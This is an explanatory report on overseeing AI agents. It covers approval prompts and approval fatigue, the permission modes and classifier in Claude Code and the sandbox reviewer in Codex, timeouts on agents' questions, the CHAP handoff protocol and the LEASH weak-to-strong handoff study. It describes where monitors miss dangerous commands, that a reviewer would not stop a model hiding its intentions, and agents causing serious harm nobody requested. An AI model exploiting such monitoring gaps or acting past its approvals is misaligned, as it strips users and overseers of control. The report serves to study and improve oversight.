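| Structure | What the overseer needs to know | When | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way handoff | Finished work, remaining work and every restriction | Once, at the transfer | A missing item affects the rest of the episode |
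| Step-level intervention | The facts and restrictions that bear on one decision | At every request | One misleading request leads to one bad decision |
| Shared control | The current situation and what the agent is trying to do | All the time | The two sides act on different pictures |

A one-way handoff needs the longest briefing. If 20 restrictions apply to the remaining work and each independently has a 95% chance of being passed on, the overseer receives all of them only 36% of the time. However, the overseer needs only one briefing and then learns by doing the work, as the coding successors did when they had only the files. Learning this way works better for facts than for restrictions. An engineer who takes over the database job can look at the tables to find out which ones the agent has copied. But a ban on deleting records before an audit may leave no trace in the database, so the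 engineer might learn of it only after breaking it.

Step-level intervention requires much less information each time, but that information has to be right every time. If each of ten requests has a 5% chance of misleading the overseer, there is a 40% chance that at least one does. The overseer is also unlikely to notice a mistake, because they see only what the agent chooses to send. Waymo's question about the school bus was short and clear, but the remote worker still answered it incorrectly. The overseer has to read a request at each switch, so longer briefings make frequent intervention less attractive. The agent needs a briefing too, because it has to keep the overseer's answer and apply it to later steps.

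Shared control leaves no pause for a briefing. Drivers who share the steering get much of the same information as the car by watching the road and feeling the wheel, but other overseers may lack information the agent has. If the operator in Tong's warehouse shared control of the robot's arm, they might push it towards the shelf because the grasp looked safe. The robot could not determine from the push alone whether the operator knew something about the shelf or hadn't seen the broken bracket.

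## Escalation, approval and interruption in language-model agents

Overseers of language-model agents most often see requests to approve a single step, with almost no briefing. A coding agent shows a command, such as one that deletes a folder, and the user answers yes or no before the agent continues. This step-level intervention was until recently standard in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's counterpart, Codex. During 2026 both companies gave much of the reviewing to a second model, partly because users were approving nearly everything.

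### Which actions need approval

Anthropic's documentation describes several permission modes for Claude Code. In manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In plan mode, it investigates and writes a plan, and normally starts editing only after the user approves it. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Another mode switches off nearly all checks.

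The classifier's rules depend mostly on whether an action can be undone and how far its effects reach. The agent may delete jobs it started in the same session, but may not irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. It may push code to the repository it is working in, but may not deploy to production or delete cloud storage in bulk. A user can lift most of these blocks by naming both the action and its target, and the permission normally covers one action. Users can also add restrictions, such as "don't push". Context compaction can remove these restrictions, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

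Codex instead lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and requires approval only for actions outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an example from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, so only 720 needed approval.

Both arrangements were designed for a user at the keyboard. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies use to build agents that operate ordinary software, the overseer can be elsewhere. An agent that needs confirmation or information can email a reviewer.

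### Attention after fifty prompts

Asking for approval before every action provides oversight only if someone reads the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these commands are probably safe, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they review larger decisions more carefully. But they may also reject a plan over a matter of taste, which rarely comes up with a single command.

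Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 13.6% of testers rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

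This decline fits with repeated requests wearing down attention, though people who approve without reading may also get through more prompts. Fatigue is only part of the problem, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The testers were not protecting their own code, so an engineer responsible for a company's customer records might do better.

The classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. It let 116 through, and the testers had rejected only six of those. Adding a human reviewer like these testers would have raised the share of blocked commands to just 89.6%. People and the classifier apparently missed many of the same commands, so a second check by a person adds little unless the person has more information or looks more carefully.

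Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and the flagged sessions are not a random sample.

Frequent prompts also lead people to switch oversight off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all checks. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had approved in advance every command starting with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

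### A model as the first reviewer

Codex can now send approval requests to a separate reviewer agent. According to OpenAI's documentation, when the main agent requests permission to act outside the sandbox, the reviewer decides whether the action should run and gives a reason. If the reviewer rejects the action, the main agent has to find a safer way or stop and ask the user.

In the example from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer refused seven of the 720 requests. The agent found another way in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three, so the user had three prompts to answer instead of 720. As with the warehouse robot, rare requests are better warnings than routine ones, but it is still unclear whether users read them more carefully.

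The reviewer correctly refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, for example by deleting data or weakening security settings. But it only checks requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues caution that it offers no guarantee and would not stop a model that hides its intentions.

Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar order of overseers, with the user as the last resort. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. If the agent is running as a background job with nobody to ask, the blocked action does not run and the agent keeps working.

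### Interruption and takeover

A user can also let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when users still had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

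Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users watch and intervene when needed. This is plausible, but a turn that doesn't stop for approval can also last longer and give users more to interrupt. Interruptions per turn could then rise even if users watched no more closely.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch easily, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people are likely to watch a screen that long. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

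Users interrupted mainly to improve the work. In 32% of cases they added technical context or corrected the agent, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's list of five common reasons does not include the agent being about to do something dangerous, although some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

Another 14% of interruptions were small takeovers, in which users either had enough help to continue alone or wanted to do the next step themselves. In a browser, users typically take over to sign in, typing a password and then handing the window back. Missing credentials or access accounted for 12% of the times Claude Code stopped by itself. Microsoft lets companies store passwords for the agent to use, which makes sign-in takeovers unnecessary but gives the agent more access.

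Designers sometimes make takeover the only option. Claude Code's classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. According to Anthropic, a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This adds effort where a quick approval would be risky.

### Questions with a deadline

In July 2026 a Claude Code user complained in *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) that the agent had asked which of several approaches to take, then chosen one and started work while the user was still thinking. The software had begun doing this when a question went unanswered for 60 seconds.

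Tsukuboshi's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* explains the setting responsible. If it is on, the agent takes whichever option is already selected when time runs out. Tsukuboshi says the default is to wait indefinitely, so Anthropic seems to have changed it at some point. Microsoft chose a third default for its computer-use agents: the request expires and the run stops.

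A 60-second timeout may suit a choice between two ways of laying out a web page, but not the deletion in the database job.

This is a reason to set the deadline and the default action separately for each question, as the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* allows. In one of its examples, a customer with two active orders asks to cancel one without saying which. The agent sends a human colleague the possible answers, a deadline and what it will do if no answer comes. Cancelling neither order is the safer default because it is easy to correct later.

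CHAP also distinguishes explicitly declining to decide from silence. An agent can declare that it should not make a decision because the evidence is insufficient, policies conflict or it lacks the authority. The system records the reason and passes the case to a suitable person. If such cases are common, the company may learn from the recorded reasons that its agents lack a tool or that a policy is unclear, which it could not learn from a log of timeouts.

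A full handoff under the protocol includes a summary, the current status, the next action, anything blocking progress and the restrictions that apply. The recipient has to accept before the system reassigns the work. In the database job, the agent would remain responsible for the migration until the engineer accepted the handoff, so one of them would always be responsible for it. Having a field for restrictions makes them harder to forget, but the agent may still state them too weakly.

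CHAP is a draft with working software, but it has not yet been compared with alternatives in real workplaces. Its designers acknowledge that structured reviews, too, could encourage people to approve requests mechanically.

### Handing over to a stronger model

If the overseer is a stronger model, its attention does not fade after 50 requests, but it is expensive to use. *LEASH* (October 2026) describes a system in which a weak agent starts each task and can hand over once to a strong agent, which keeps control to the end. The weak agent then becomes a kind of overseer that can make the strong agent reconsider an action but cannot take back control.

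The agents operate a desktop computer through screenshots, clicks and typing. The strong agent is Claude Opus 5, and the weak one is a smaller model whose internal activity the researchers can read. A second copy of Opus 5, called the manager, divides each task into subgoals and checks from screenshots whether the agent has reached them.

The decision to hand over depends on an uncertainty score. The researchers first let the weak agent attempt a separate set of 99 tasks. They recorded its hidden state, a long list of numbers inside the model, before each task and after it generated each action. They labelled the states before a task by whether the task succeeded, and those after an action mainly by whether the agent reached the current subgoal. For a new state h, the score is

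u(h) = (distance from h to the average success)² − (distance from h to the average failure)².

The distances account for how much the numbers normally vary. A high score means the state looks more like past failures than past successes.

Suppose a single number described each state, with an average of 0 for successes, 2 for failures and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A state at 1.5 would have a score of 1.5² − 0.5² = 2. If both groups follow bell curves of the same shape, then

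log-odds of failure = u/2 + log-odds of failure before seeing the state.

The score can be converted to a probability of failure. If success and failure were equally likely beforehand, a score of 2 means e to 1 odds of failure, or a 73% chance.

The system checks the score before the task starts and after each of the weak agent's actions. The researchers set the thresholds so that a quarter of the 99 tasks would go to the strong agent at the start and another quarter partway through. At a handoff, Opus 5 receives the instruction, the current screenshot, up to six of the weak agent's recent steps, and a note that those steps did not complete the task.

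After the handoff, the weak model checks the strong one at its first step and every third step after that:

1. The system adds the strong agent's actions to the weak model's history as if the weak model had taken them.
2. The weak model proposes a next action. The system never runs this action or shows it to the strong agent, and uses only the hidden state behind it.
3. If the score is in the top 10% of those from the earlier tasks, the system discards the action the strong agent was about to take.
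4. The strong agent has to state briefly where the task stands, whether its approach can still work and, if not, what it will change. It then chooses an action again, with more effort spent on reasoning.

The strong agent may choose the same action. The system allows at most six such interventions per task and stops intervening once two have changed the action. This limits how much a weak and sometimes mistaken observer can disrupt a run that is going well.

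### What the handoffs achieved

The researchers tested four weak agents on 262 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, with a limit of 50 actions per task. They compared the system with a baseline that handed over the same share of tasks at random.

| Weak agent | Success alone | Random handoff | Handoff by score | Tasks handed over | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 42.4% | 60.0% | 67.2% | 45% | $0.36 |
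| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37.4% | 61.7% | 73.7% | 64% | $0.41 |
| Nemotron-3 | 45.0% | 55.4% | 66.0% | 43% | $0.35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.9% | 63.3% | 69.9% | 51% | $0.36 |

Opus 5 alone succeeded on 72.90% of tasks at $0.5094 per task. The best pair, with Qwen3.5, succeeded on 73.66% at $0.4117, which is 19.2% cheaper. The pair succeeded on only two more tasks out of 262, so its success rate matched that of Opus 5.

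The manager reduces the saving because it is the expensive model. With the manager but no handoffs, the Qwen3.5 agent cost $0.137 per task, a third of the full system's cost, but succeeded only 41% of the time.

The timing of handoffs also had some effect. Of the tasks that LEASH handed over most often, 64.6% succeeded, compared with 60.4% when the researchers shuffled the handoff times. Shuffling also raised the cost per task from $0.67 to $0.79. The check before the start was less useful. Without any oversight after the handoff, 71.7% of tasks succeeded with only the check during the work, and 67.9% with both checks.

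### The separate effect of oversight after the handoff

The Qwen3.5 system succeeded on 67.9% of tasks without the weak model's checks and 73.7% with them, a difference of 15 tasks. The checks cost less than a cent per task, but most of the gain probably did not come from them. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of tasks, grouped by what happened in the run with the checks.

| Tasks | Number | Solved with checks | Solved without checks | Solved by Opus 5 alone |
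|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent kept control | 94 | 71 | 68 | 73 |
| Handed over, no intervention | 137 | 102 | 95 | 102 |
| Handed over, at least one intervention | 31 | 20 | 15 | 16 |
| All | 262 | 193 | 178 | 191 |

Ten of the 15 extra successes were on tasks where the weak model never intervened. The strong agent does not see the weak model's proposals, so a check that doesn't lead to an intervention cannot help it. Those ten must come from other differences between the two runs, such as which tasks the weak agent handed over. On the 131 tasks handed over in both runs, the run with checks had only two more successes. A fair estimate of the checks' effect is therefore two to five tasks, and even that could be chance. The researchers acknowledge that their evaluation does not isolate the effect.

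There is better evidence that a weak model can detect when a strong one is having difficulty. When it worked alone, Opus 5 solved 52% of the tasks that had an intervention and 74% of the other tasks that the weak agent handed over. The weak model's score therefore identified tasks that were hard for both models, without access to the strong model's internal state.

### Failure risk as a stand-in

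LEASH relies on the kind of failure score that *Calibration Is Not Control* found to be a poor guide to the benefit of handing over. LEASH's proof that relying on this score makes the best use of a fixed budget covers only the check made before the agent starts, and it assumes that the benefit of handing over never falls as the score rises.

The OSWorld results suggest why the stand-in worked here. Opus 5 alone solved 70% of the tasks that the weak agent handed over and 78% of those it kept. Because Opus 5's chance of success varied so little, the benefit of handing over depended mostly on the weak agent's risk of failure. The weak agent also seems to have done little damage before handing over. Opus 5 solved 122 of the 168 handed-over tasks when it took over partway with the manager's help, compared with 118 when it worked alone from the start.

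The experiment did not directly test the choice to rely on failure risk, because none of the alternatives estimated the benefit of a handoff. Random handoff uses no information, and the researchers' two other methods also look for signs that the weak agent is doing badly. Relying on failure risk led the system to pay for the strong agent in the other 46 tasks, which still failed. With a score that also predicted the strong agent's chances of success, the system might have stopped some of these tasks early.

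The score is also a weak predictor. For the two agents with published figures, a step from a failing part of a task scored higher than one from a successful part only 58% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The system can tolerate this because an unnecessary handoff only costs money, and after a missed warning the weak agent often only wastes a few more clicks. If a single missed step could destroy the records, a score this weak would give little protection.

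### Raising success and preventing harm

Experiments like this measure whether handoffs help finish more tasks, but approval prompts mainly exist to prevent harm. OSWorld gives a failed task the same score whether the agent clicked around in a menu or deleted the user's photos. Suppose an agent completes 74 of 100 tasks under one handoff rule but destroys data in two of the failures, while under another rule it completes 70 and destroys nothing. The benchmark would rank the first rule higher, even though the second is better if losing data once is worse than leaving two tasks unfinished.

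The two purposes also need different timing. LEASH hands over control right after the action that raises the score, which is early enough for an agent that keeps opening and closing the same photo, but too late for one that has just deleted it. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that people should step in before consequential, hard-to-reverse actions, because approving a payment after it has gone through is too late.

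Shi and DiFranzo also examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly described the tools an agent can use and 37 clearly described the records it leaves, but only six clearly showed where someone could stop the agent and only two clearly showed how to recover from a mistake. They chose sources with plenty of technical detail, so typical documentation may be even less clear. Developers may also have safeguards that they do not describe.

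Irreversible actions are also rare, which makes harm hard to study by counting finished tasks. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions from its customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. To measure protection against such actions, researchers have to insert dangerous ones deliberately, as both Anthropic and OpenAI did, and the results then depend on how realistic the inserted actions are.

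A handoff can raise the success rate but also increase the possible harm. In two of the three detailed examples in LEASH, the weak agent was stuck clicking through menus, and Opus 5 finished the task by switching to typed commands. Typed commands are faster and more powerful than clicks, but a wrong one can do much more damage. The checks after the handoff might not catch a harmful command, because in them the strong agent assesses whether its approach is working, not whether it is safe. A rule that requires approval before deleting files applies whichever agent is in control.
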